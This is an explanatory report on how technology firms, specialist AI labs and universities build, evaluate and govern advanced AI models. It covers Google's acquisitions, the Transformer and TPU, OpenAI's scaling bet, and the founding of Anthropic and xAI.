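# Who has the expertise to build, test and answer for advanced AI: technology firms, specialist labs and universities

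## What it takes to build, test and govern an advanced AI system

Advanced AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are large computer programs that learn from data how to write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Most people who develop or study them work in one of three kinds of organisation. Large technology firms, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, were already big in another computing market before they developed advanced AI. Specialist labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies founded to develop advanced AI models. Universities teach the researchers and publish much of the science.

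"Expertise in AI" can mean at least three abilities, and having one doesn't guarantee the others. Building is making a system that works. Evaluating is finding out what it can do and how it fails. Governing is deciding who may use it and on what terms, and answering for the harm if that decision turns out badly. Success in search, phones, cloud computing, chips or trading might be good evidence of one of these abilities and no evidence of another.

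### Building

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, an analysis of AI research with figures up to about 2022, lists the inputs as data, skilled people and computing power. Analysts measure computing power, or compute, in arithmetic operations or in chips, often as H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

Most of the data goes into pretraining, in which the model predicts the next fragment of a text and a program measures the error, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve later predictions. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models have trained on tens of trillions of these fragments for more than 100 days. Figures for the newest models are incomplete because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing them for several of their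 largest models.

Pretraining produces a good predictor but not yet a good assistant. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers show it examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Both stages take skill. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, its researchers credited improvements in both pretraining and post-training, which Fortune (2025) reported surprised people who thought pretraining could yield few further gains. OpenAI likewise attributed GPT-6 Astra to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, according to a statement in Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*.

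Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and written papers do not fully convey. A paper can describe a model's design exactly and still leave out how the engineers noticed that a training run was going wrong, or what they tried before finding a fix. Deep learning involves a lot of experimentation, and the uncodified part of the knowledge, as Brookings puts it, "resides in scientists". A company can therefore gain this knowledge by hiring people and lose it when they resign.

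Skill can sometimes make up for having less compute. Stanford HAI points to OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but got comparable results on several benchmarks (standard tests) because its developers carefully pruned, de-duplicated and selected their training data. The comparison doesn't cover all benchmarks, and the smaller model does not replace the larger one.

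Developers can also start from someone else's work. In distillation, a developer collects the outputs of a model, usually a stronger one, and trains another model to imitate them. The developer gets some of the results of the original research without having to do it, so a distilled model's good scores don't show that the company behind it could have made the original.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it, though some licences forbid commercial use or set other conditions. The developer usually keeps the details of training private. Stanford HAI found that developers had not released the training code for 80 of the 95 models from 2025 that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable (for performance, historical significance or citations). Only four had open-source training code.

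### Testing and governing

An evaluator can test a system without being able to build it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial facial-recognition systems had gender and racial biases. They needed a well-designed test and a way to run the systems on it, but not a data centre. Brookings uses the case to argue for outside audits.

Outside evaluators depend on developers most for access. Someone who can only type questions into a finished product can find bad answers, but may not be able to find out why they occur or whether the model behaved differently before the developer added its safeguards. Evaluators can learn much more with access to weights, training data and internal records, but developers have been disclosing less to the public. Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, reports that average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency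 Index, which measures what developers disclose about data, compute, risks and policies, fell from 58 points to 40 in a year. Disclosure was often lowest for the most capable models.

Test design is a skill of its own. Stanford HAI notes that models now master within months tests designed to last for years, and a test that every good model passes can't be used to compare them. Some tests also need experts from outside computing, such as a biologist to check whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen. Developers know their own models best, but they have a conflict of interest because they also sell them. Third-party evaluation, meaning testing or review by an organisation that did not build the model, reduces this conflict, though an evaluator that relies on the developer for access is not entirely free of it.

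Governing an AI system first requires someone with the authority to delay a release or withdraw a product. That person needs technical staff who can tell a worrying test result from a harmless one. Someone must also be accountable to a court, a regulator or the people affected if the system causes harm. Many developers have published safety frameworks, which are rules on which risks they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. European law spreads duties more widely, between the provider, which places a system or model on the market under its name, and the deployer, which uses a system in its work.

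Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon in late 2026 involved building, testing and governing an advanced system. Google announced the model on 28 October but at first let only the US government and a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders try it while the company worked on safeguards (Newsroom America, *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model*, 2026). Thirteen days after the announcement, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). Outsiders helped test the model, but Google built it, selected the defenders and announced the wider release itself, so much depends on how well one company does all three jobs.

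### Who leads in late 2026

The strongest public models in December 2026 come from two specialist labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, and one large technology firm, Google. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic presents the model as its most capable generally available one for technical fields. OpenAI describes Astra as "our new frontier model for your hardest projects" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Kavukcuoglu (2026) calls Google's Carbon "our strongest model" in *Gemini 4 Carbon*.

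Each company can point to a test that it wins. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Anthropic reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Carbon. In the same table, Carbon leads Fable on business workflows by 53.9% to 51.4%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scores 74.6% and GPT-6 Astra 68.1%, but the table omits the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI puts that model nine points above its predecessor on the same test, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). That would put it at about 77%, narrowly ahead of Fable, if the two companies ran the test in the same way, which they may not have.

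The gaps look small in an outside measurement. Franzen (2026) reports in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* that in October the evaluator Artificial Analysis scored Carbon at 59 on its index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. That top three doesn't include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the order may already be different. The top was also crowded in March 2026, when Stanford HAI found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 points of one another in a ranking based on human votes between pairs of answers. Anthropic was first with 1,503.

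Long leads have become rare. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. Leads would probably last longer if one company had a secret that the others could not work out. Several organisations seem able to build a frontier model, so this month's ranking is a poor guide to who has the expertise.

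### Counting the builders

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 on Epoch AI's list, as Stanford HAI reported it from a snapshot of 12 February 2026. Universities produced one, companies and universities together produced five, and other organisations produced two. OpenAI had the most with 19, followed by Google with 12 and Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud firm, with 11. Anthropic had seven, xAI five, Meta three and Nvidia two.

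Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and IBM are not among the twenty organisations shown. The list includes organisations with only one model, so each of the four had at most one. This is a marked change for Microsoft, which ranks fourth over the whole period from 2014 to 2025, with 42 notable models, behind Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Epoch's staff compile the count by hand, and Stanford HAI warns that it is not a census. Under Epoch AI's published criteria, a model qualifies if it advances the state of the art, has over a million monthly users, is highly cited or historically significant, or cost more than $1 million to train (or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, if that is greater). Staff can also add models at their discretion. The cost rule by itself tilts the list towards companies, since a model can qualify by being expensive to train even if nobody learned much from it. Citations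 might tilt it back towards universities, but they take years to build up. Very few models from 2025 can have reached the citation threshold by February 2026, whether it is the 5,000 given in Epoch's documentation or the 1,000 given in its overview of the database.

Other gaps affect companies too. Less prominent models can take months to enter the database, and specialised fields such as audio get thinner coverage. Epoch prefers the version of a model that used the most compute, so a family of related models may count once. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic, 19 releases to seven, reflects how often each company releases something distinct at least as much as how good it is at building. Still, only a very large number of overlooked university models would reverse the 87-to-one ratio. The count covers only building, so a university that designed the year's best safety test, or a firm that ran other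 companies' models responsibly, would get no credit for it.

### What older theories predict for incumbents

Long before chatbots, management scholars debated when a firm's success with one technology carries over to a new one. Three of their theories are relevant to AI, and they predict different outcomes for incumbents (firms already established in a market).

The economist Teece (1986), in *Profiting from Technological Innovation*, asked why innovators so often earn little from their innovations while imitators and others do well. He argued that a firm needs complementary assets to profit from an invention, such as customers, factories or, in AI, data centres. Where imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of those assets, which Teece thought were more likely to be large firms. An incumbent entering AI should therefore do well even if somebody else invents the best model. There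 is some sign of this already, as the specialist lab Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through the platforms of three large technology firms (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry) as well as its own.

The prediction weakens where imitation is hard. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a book chapter on the same framework, uses the term "regime of appropriability" for the conditions that determine how much of the profit an innovator can keep. Trade secrets work better when knowledge is tacit, by which Teece meant that people can pass it on only by demonstration. A lab whose training know-how is mostly in its researchers' heads can therefore bargain with the cloud companies. Distillation of its models and poaching of its staff both weaken its bargaining position.

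Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use, depends largely on the related knowledge it already has. Firms that do their own research therefore make better use of other people's. The incumbent's size hardly matters here. A search company with years of machine-learning research behind it should be able to follow the frontier closely, while an equally wealthy company without that research should struggle even to judge which model to buy or whom to hire. On this view, published work is more useful to some organisations than to others. Google researchers described the Transformer, the design underlying ChatGPT, in an open paper in 2017, but only organisations that already understood the field could do much with it.

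Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, in *Architectural Innovation* (1990), gave the most pessimistic forecast for established firms. They studied the makers of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Each new generation of machines used mostly familiar parts but fitted them together differently, and the leading firms kept losing their position. These firms had built their knowledge of the old arrangement into their structure, which shaped which teams talked to each other, which problems they looked for and what they ignored. Engineers at one leading firm, Kasper, examined a rival machine from Canon and dismissed it as a copy of their own.

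Henderson and Clark's argument suggests that an incumbent will treat a general-purpose AI model as one more component for its existing product, hand it to the teams that run that product, and miss what a new company sees, so its experience can be a handicap. The argument doesn't fit AI perfectly, because a large language model is arguably both a new component and a new arrangement of components, which Henderson and Clark classed separately as radical innovation. It applies best to how a search engine or phone company reorganises around AI, and less well to how anyone trains a model.

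These theories lead to different predictions about a hypothetical firm with a billion customers, ample data centres and no AI research of its own. Under Teece's theory, it could prosper by selling models that others built. Cohen and Levinthal would expect it to choose badly among those models and learn little from using them. An excellent research group would largely remove their objection, but Henderson and Clark's would remain if the group had to work within an organisation designed for the old product. Only Teece's prediction is directly about profit, and a firm can fulfil it without knowing how to build or test a frontier model.

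## Google: a search company that bought and grew its own AI research

When neural networks began to work well, Google already had customers, data centres, money and staff who could judge the networks' value. Kopytoff (2014), in *For Google, a leg up in the artificial intelligence arms race*, traces the company's AI work in search results, translation and spam filtering almost to its founding. In 2011 some of its engineers and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng started a research group, Google Brain, to work on neural networks (programs with layers of simple units, which learn by adjusting the connections between them). Much of the rest of Google's expertise came from a university and a start-up.

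### From a bedroom in Toronto

In 2012 two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their adviser Geoffrey Hinton entered an annual contest for programs that recognise objects in photographs. Their neural network, AlexNet, had about 60 million parameters in eight layers. The first five layers slid small pattern detectors across the image, and the last three combined the results into a choice among 1,000 categories. Each program could make five guesses per image. The Toronto entry, which averaged several versions of the network, got all five wrong for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

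Building AlexNet didn't require a large company. The training images came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs built by Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025) describes how Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, adjusting and retraining it for a year. A Swiss group had won four image contests in 2011 with a similar network, but on smaller datasets, and most of the field took little notice. Krizhevsky and his colleagues published AlexNet's design, but a company that wanted the experience they had gained during that year had to hire them.

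Hinton and his students formed a company, DNNresearch, and auctioned it in December 2012, as Metz (2021) recounts in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*. Hinton ran the auction by email from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe, according to an extract from Metz's book in Technology Times. The Chinese search company Baidu had already offered $12 million, and then bid against Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old London start-up. Google won with $44 million, according to 3M's blog Inside Angle, or nearly $15 million for each of the company's three members.

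After the acquisition, Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google, and the deal supported his graduate students, according to the university's *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*. Google had also just given his research group $600,000.

A year later Google bought DeepMind. Kopytoff gives a reported price of $400 million to $500 million for a company with about 50 employees and no commercial product, though its researchers had published work on a system that taught itself to play seven Atari games. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quotes a report that Google bought the company largely for its talent and that Larry Page, Google's chief executive, led the deal himself. Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put the price above $500 million and reported that Google had agreed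 to set up an ethics board to prevent abuse of the technology. Google and DeepMind later declined to say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not tell whether it had any authority.

Google bought these researchers' employer, but all three later left. Sutskever left in 2015 to help found OpenAI, and Krizhevsky and Hinton had also left by the middle of 2023.

### What the search business supplied

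Advertising next to search results paid for all of this. The business also produced a lot of data, including search histories, locations and purchases. These records help to rank results or predict what a user wants, and analysts in 2014 expected Google to use DeepMind for those tasks. The records are less obviously useful for a model that learns from general text, where Google's long experience of collecting and sorting web pages probably helped more.

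Search contributed most clearly to Google's AI research through computing. Google's engineers had discussed special chips for their data centres since 2006, but the few programs that needed them could run almost for free on spare capacity. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), that changed in 2013, when a projection showed that Google would have to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day, with neural networks recognising the speech. Doing so with conventional processors would have been very expensive. Google therefore designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and had it running in data centres 15 months after the project began.

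A neural network mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. General-purpose processors can do this, but they devote much of their circuitry to scheduling instructions and fetching data. The first TPU had a 256-by-256 grid of small units that each multiplied two numbers and added the product to a running sum. Weights stayed in the grid while data flowed across it, which avoided many memory accesses. Control circuits took up only 2% of the chip. The TPU also used 8-bit whole numbers instead of the more precise numbers common in scientific computing. Multiplying 8-bit numbers can take a sixth of the energy, and they are usually precise enough to run a trained network.

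Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip on six of Google's own applications. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster and performed 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The comparison somewhat favours the TPU, because Google tested its own product on its own workload with the Nvidia chip's boost mode off. The fast responses that Google's services required also kept the Nvidia chip from working at full capacity. But those were the applications Google had to pay to run. A company that runs the same few networks for hundreds of millions of people can recover the cost of designing a chip, while a university or a small lab can't.

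The first TPU only ran networks that had already been trained, and Google kept buying graphics chips for training. Later generations could also train networks, and Google used them to train its first Gemini models. By then, the search business had given Google a supply of advanced chips that did not depend on Nvidia, which was rare among AI developers.

### The Transformer

Google's most influential AI research needed almost none of these advantages. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, a design for neural networks that turn one sequence, such as an English sentence, into another, such as its German translation.

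The best earlier systems were mostly recurrent. They read a sentence one word at a time, and each step needed the result of the step before. This made training slow, because a chip that could do thousands of calculations at once had to finish processing one word before starting the next. It also made connections between distant words hard to learn, because information about the first word had to pass through every step up to the last. The Transformer removed recurrence and relied on attention, which lets each word draw information directly from any other. Earlier systems had used attention too, but nearly always alongside a recurrent network.

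For each word (strictly, each word or piece of a word) the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with every word's key, and a close match means that the other word is relevant. It then mixes the values in proportion to their relevance. For all words at once, the calculation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

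Here *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values. The product of *Q* and *K* gives every word a relevance score for every other word, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. Dividing by the square root of *d<sub>k</sub>*, the length of each key, offsets the tendency of longer keys to produce larger scores. Very large scores would push nearly all the weight onto one word and leave the network with almost no signal to learn from.

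The Transformer does this eight times in parallel in each layer, with different learned versions of the queries, keys and values, so it can follow several kinds of relationship at once. Attention by itself ignores word order, so the design also adds a pattern of numbers that marks each position. The drawback is that doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, because the model compares every word with every other.

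Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation using BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Their large model scored 28.4 from English to German, two points above the best earlier result, which came from several models combined. From English to French it scored 41.8, against 41.3 for the best earlier combination, and they estimated that training it took about a fiftieth of the arithmetic. A smaller version trained in 12 hours also beat all earlier systems on German, but not on French.

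The large model trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia chips, using sentences from a standard public collection. A well-funded university group could have afforded that final run, but perhaps not the "countless model variants" that the paper credits one author, Niki Parmar, with building and testing.

Google's main contribution was putting the right people in the same building. According to *Transformers*, a Financial Times feature on the team, Noam Shazeer joined after overhearing two of his future co-authors talk in a hallway. He had come to Google in 2000, when it had roughly 200 employees, and had helped build the search engine's spelling correction. *Attention Is All You Need* credits him with the scaled form of attention in the formula above and with running several copies of it in parallel. His career is about the most direct example of expertise moving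 from search into AI.

### The authors leave

All eight authors eventually left Google, most of them to start companies.

| Author | After leaving Google |
|---|---|
| Illia Polosukhin | Co-founded NEAR, now a blockchain company, in 2017 |
| Aidan Gomez | Co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, in 2019 |
| Łukasz Kaiser | Joined OpenAI in 2021 |
| Jakob Uszkoreit | Co-founded Inceptive, which designs RNA medicines, in 2021 |
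| Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar | Co-founded Adept in late 2021, then Essential AI |
| Noam Shazeer | Co-founded the chatbot company Character.AI in late 2021, returned in 2024, joined OpenAI in 2026 |
| Llion Jones | Co-founded Sakana AI in 2023 |

Anyone could read the paper, so others could learn the idea without hiring the researchers who left Google. OpenAI used the Transformer design for its first GPT model in 2018, three years before Kaiser arrived, and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

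Google used its own invention, the Transformer, in BERT, a model that analyses text. It published BERT in 2018 and began using it to interpret search queries in 2019. Google also developed chatbots. It described Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not release either to the general public as a product. Shazeer had worked on both, and after he left he built the kind of chatbot that Google had kept back. He returned in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character.AI, according to MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026).

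### Gemini

In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a rival to ChatGPT. Its promotional material included a wrong answer about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In April Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Until then the two large research groups, Brain based mainly in California and DeepMind in London, had separate leaders and projects.

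The merged group released the first Gemini models in December 2023. Google reported that the largest beat the previous best results on 30 of 32 standard tests, but the models did not end GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index. Google did not have a model widely regarded as a leader until it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and it then lost that position.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May 2026 that the next major model would arrive in June. Most observers expected it to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it never came out (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Google released smaller, cheaper models while OpenAI and Anthropic moved ahead. Shazeer, by then one of Gemini's leaders, went to OpenAI in June. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for predicting protein structures, went to Anthropic.

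In August Hassabis gave up day-to-day management to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the group's chief technology officer, took over Gemini. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had worked there for 27 years, left at the same time to start a research company with three other well-known Google engineers. Alphabet invested in that company and agreed to supply its computing, so it kept some connection to them. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5%.

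Eight weeks later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. At first only a group of cybersecurity partners could use it, while Google went through the US government's voluntary pre-release process. According to Mills, Bloomberg reported that some employees had found the model's performance lacking in internal tests, and Google called the report inaccurate. Google opened Argon to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The stronger Carbon followed within weeks, and then Neon, a cheaper model for coding and analysis (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*).

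By late 2026 Google was therefore back among the leaders. It is too early to tell whether Google can keep up after losing some of its most prominent people. Hassabis was already praising Gemini 4 in his August note to staff, so much of the work on it probably predates the departures. The next generation of models will be better evidence.

### Why Google was late

Google may have taken years to get from the Transformer to Bard because it was protecting its search revenue. Search advertising brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. A chatbot that gives a single answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links, and each answer costs more to produce. Google also had more to lose from mistakes than a start-up did. CNBC reported that Dean told staff in December 2022 that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because of the risk to its reputation.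 Dean had an interest in presenting the delay as prudence, but the market's reaction to Bard's error suggests that the risk was real.

A second possibility is that Google's senior managers underestimated how many people would want a chatbot. Some people at the company must have seen the potential for a product, since Google had built two chatbots and Shazeer left to build another. OpenAI was also surprised by the demand for ChatGPT, which it had introduced as a research preview.

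Others blame Google's organisation. Two research groups with separate priorities work poorly when a single training run needs a large share of a company's chips. Google merged them within five months of ChatGPT's release, which suggests that its managers thought so too. In 2026 its flagship model was delayed, even though everyone at Google knew by then what the product was and the company had already put AI-written answers into its search results. Mills cites earlier reporting that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason. A technical failure in training could also have caused the delay, and Google has not published an account of it.

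Caution seems to best explain why Google held back chatbots it already had. But it doesn't explain why Google took so long to match GPT-4 after deciding to compete. That delay was more likely due to how the company was organised.

### The case against the three theories

Cohen and Levinthal's theory of absorptive capacity explains Google's purchases well. Google had its own neural-network group in 2012, so it could see that a student project was worth $44 million, and its new employees had colleagues who could use what they knew. But Baidu, Microsoft and DeepMind also recognised the value of the same three people, so prior knowledge alone did not set Google apart. The theory also does little to explain why Google, which understood the Transformer better than anyone else, let another company release the first mass product.

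Henderson and Clark would have expected that. When Google bought DeepMind, the analysts Kopytoff interviewed assumed that AI would improve products Google already had. One of them said that "you won't be able to point to a specific product" and credit AI for it. Google used BERT this way, as a better component for search. But Henderson and Clark described engineers who failed to recognise a new arrangement, whereas Google's engineers built one and the company chose not to release it. That is at least partly a problem of incentives, which a firm can have even when its staff recognise the change.

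Teece's prediction looks much better now than it did in 2022, when it looked wrong. Google had published its invention, others had imitated it, and the first company to profit from a mass-market chatbot had neither a search engine nor data centres on Google's scale. But Google still had its chips, cash and existing users when it decided to compete. Gemini had passed 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to the Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026), while Google's best model was behind its rivals'. Google can also earn money from AI it sells through other companies, as in its contract with Apple, and from AI that others build, as with its stake in Anthropic.

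These assets would have been much less useful for building models without the researchers. Google began hiring researchers and buying their companies about a decade before ChatGPT, when it could still get the three people behind the field's most important result for $44 million. An equally profitable search company that started hiring researchers in 2023 would have had to pay far more for them, and would have had fewer people able to judge whom to hire.

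## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: new companies that reached the front

Ilya Sutskever, one of the three people for whom Google had paid $44 million, left Google in 2015 to help start OpenAI. His co-founders included Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, Greg Brockman, a former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, and Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX. They set up OpenAI that December as a non-profit laboratory. It had no customers, data centres or earlier products. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but far less arrived in the first years.

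### From four authors to thirty-one

OpenAI's early researchers spent much of their time on robots and on programs that played video games. In 2018 four of them took Google's published Transformer design and trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. The training took a month on eight graphics chips, which many university groups could have afforded. After further training on particular tasks, such as answering exam questions, the model beat most systems that other researchers had designed for those tasks alone. OpenAI used the same approach for its next two models but made them much larger.

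| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text | Authors of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2018 | 117 million | about 7,000 books | 4 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 gigabytes | 6 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 gigabytes | 31 |

The work changed as the author list grew. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a workshop participant compared GPT-3 to a particle accelerator experiment, which needs many people with different backgrounds. They were needed to run experiments, build and maintain the computers, develop the algorithms, and look for ways the model could cause harm. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, still a small number compared with Google's research staff at the time.

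*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) gives the usual rule that training takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of text fragments (tokens). For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), so training took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A thousand H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would need about nine days. OpenAI had only older, slower chips, in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

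### The bet on scale

OpenAI paid for a model more than a hundred times larger than its last one because cheap experiments had given it a forecast. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and nine co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They had trained many Transformers of different sizes and measured the loss of each, meaning its average error in predicting the next token. The loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or compute. In the form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses, the relation is

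$$L(C)=L_{\infty}+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *A* and α are positive numbers that researchers fit to their measurements. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is a floor that no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Kaplan and his co-authors left the floor out, and later researchers added it to get a better fit. Subtracting the floor from the loss and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line with slope −α. A lab can train a series of small models, fit a line to their results, and estimate the loss of a much more expensive model before paying to train it.

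The returns are poor because the exponents are small. In the 2020 experiments, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95 when nothing else limited performance. Halving the loss that way would take 13 to 14 doublings, or a model more than 10,000 times as large. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute reduced the loss by only about 11%.

The expense was worth considering because the trend was so regular. GPT-3's loss was close to the line that Kaplan and his co-authors had drawn from much smaller models. But the formula predicts only loss, which is not why customers buy a model, so OpenAI also had to hope that slightly better prediction would bring useful new abilities. It did with GPT-3, which could often do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, without further training, and was much better at this than GPT-2. The slope of the line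 could also have changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the relation as a local pattern in the measurements, whose slope can differ under different conditions.

OpenAI's scaling result was public, and Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had published a similar one in 2017. OpenAI's version was also partly wrong. Kaplan and his co-authors advised using extra compute mainly to train larger models, with only modest increases in data. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and their 70-billion-parameter model beat one with 280 billion parameters because it was trained on far more text. By that spring Google had the Transformer, its own chips and a better scaling rule than OpenAI's, but OpenAI still released ChatGPT first. OpenAI's advantage at that point seems to have come more from its willingness to put most of its money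 into one idea than from superior knowledge.

OpenAI also learned how to turn a good predictor into something people wanted to use. It paid people to rank the model's answers, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used reinforcement learning to push the main model towards answers that the second one rated highly. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The same work led to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The company had a few hundred employees then and has about 4,500 now.

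### The staff who founded Anthropic

Several of the people behind GPT-3 left OpenAI before ChatGPT appeared. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who had led its safety and policy work, founded Anthropic with colleagues in early 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists seven co-founders. Four of them (Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) were among the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling paper. Brown was also first author on the GPT-3 paper.

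Anyone could read both papers, but the founders also had the tacit knowledge behind them. Dario Amodei had begun building that knowledge at two search companies, Baidu and Google, before working at either lab. Anthropic released its first Claude model in March 2023. A year later, about three years after the company was founded, Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 at the top of a widely followed ranking based on human votes.

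### How fast xAI caught up

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded xAI in March 2023. He recruited eleven co-founders, most of them from DeepMind, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. One of them, Kyle Kosic, had worked at OpenAI since 2021 and returned there after 13 months at xAI.

xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, after eight months, but it was well behind GPT-4. In 2024 the company built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. Grok 3 took first place in the human-vote ranking in February 2025, just under two years after the founding. xAI was still close to the leader in March 2026. A company that began with no staff and no models had taken less time than Anthropic to reach the top of the same list.

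xAI reached the front within two years, which limits how much of the know-how can have been secret. If the leading labs had methods that outsiders could neither work out nor acquire by hiring, xAI caught up without them. Published research supplied part of what it needed, and people who had trained large models elsewhere supplied more. Building such a model was also easier in 2023 than in 2019, when nobody could be sure it would be worth having.

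xAI may have had some less creditable help too. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网, in *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议* (2026), relays reports that its engineers spent months training a coding model on the outputs of Claude. After Anthropic cut off their access, they are said to have continued through personal accounts and an intermediary until mid-May 2026. Musk had already acknowledged that xAI partly used OpenAI's models to train Grok, and called the practice common. How much of Grok 3's success depended on distillation isn't publicly known.

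xAI's later losses suggest that a company can easily lose the knowledge it hires. By the same account, its pretraining team shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to May 2026, the coding project went through at least four leaders within months, and someone deleted important training data by mistake. By mid-June every original co-founder except Musk had left, according to 字母榜's *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), a Chinese report on the engineers who stayed.

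SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had absorbed xAI in February. In August it bought Cursor, the maker of a popular AI programming tool, for $60 billion, and Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", as Pearl (2026) recounts in *Not 'Used to Losing'*. The price was more than a thousand times what Google had paid for Sutskever and his colleagues, though it covered a product and its customers as well as talent.

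The departures may not fully explain xAI's fall in the rankings. Rivals were improving quickly, perhaps with growing help from their own AI models, so xAI might have fallen even with its team intact. But it had plenty of chips, so many that it began renting them to Anthropic.

### Renting from competitors

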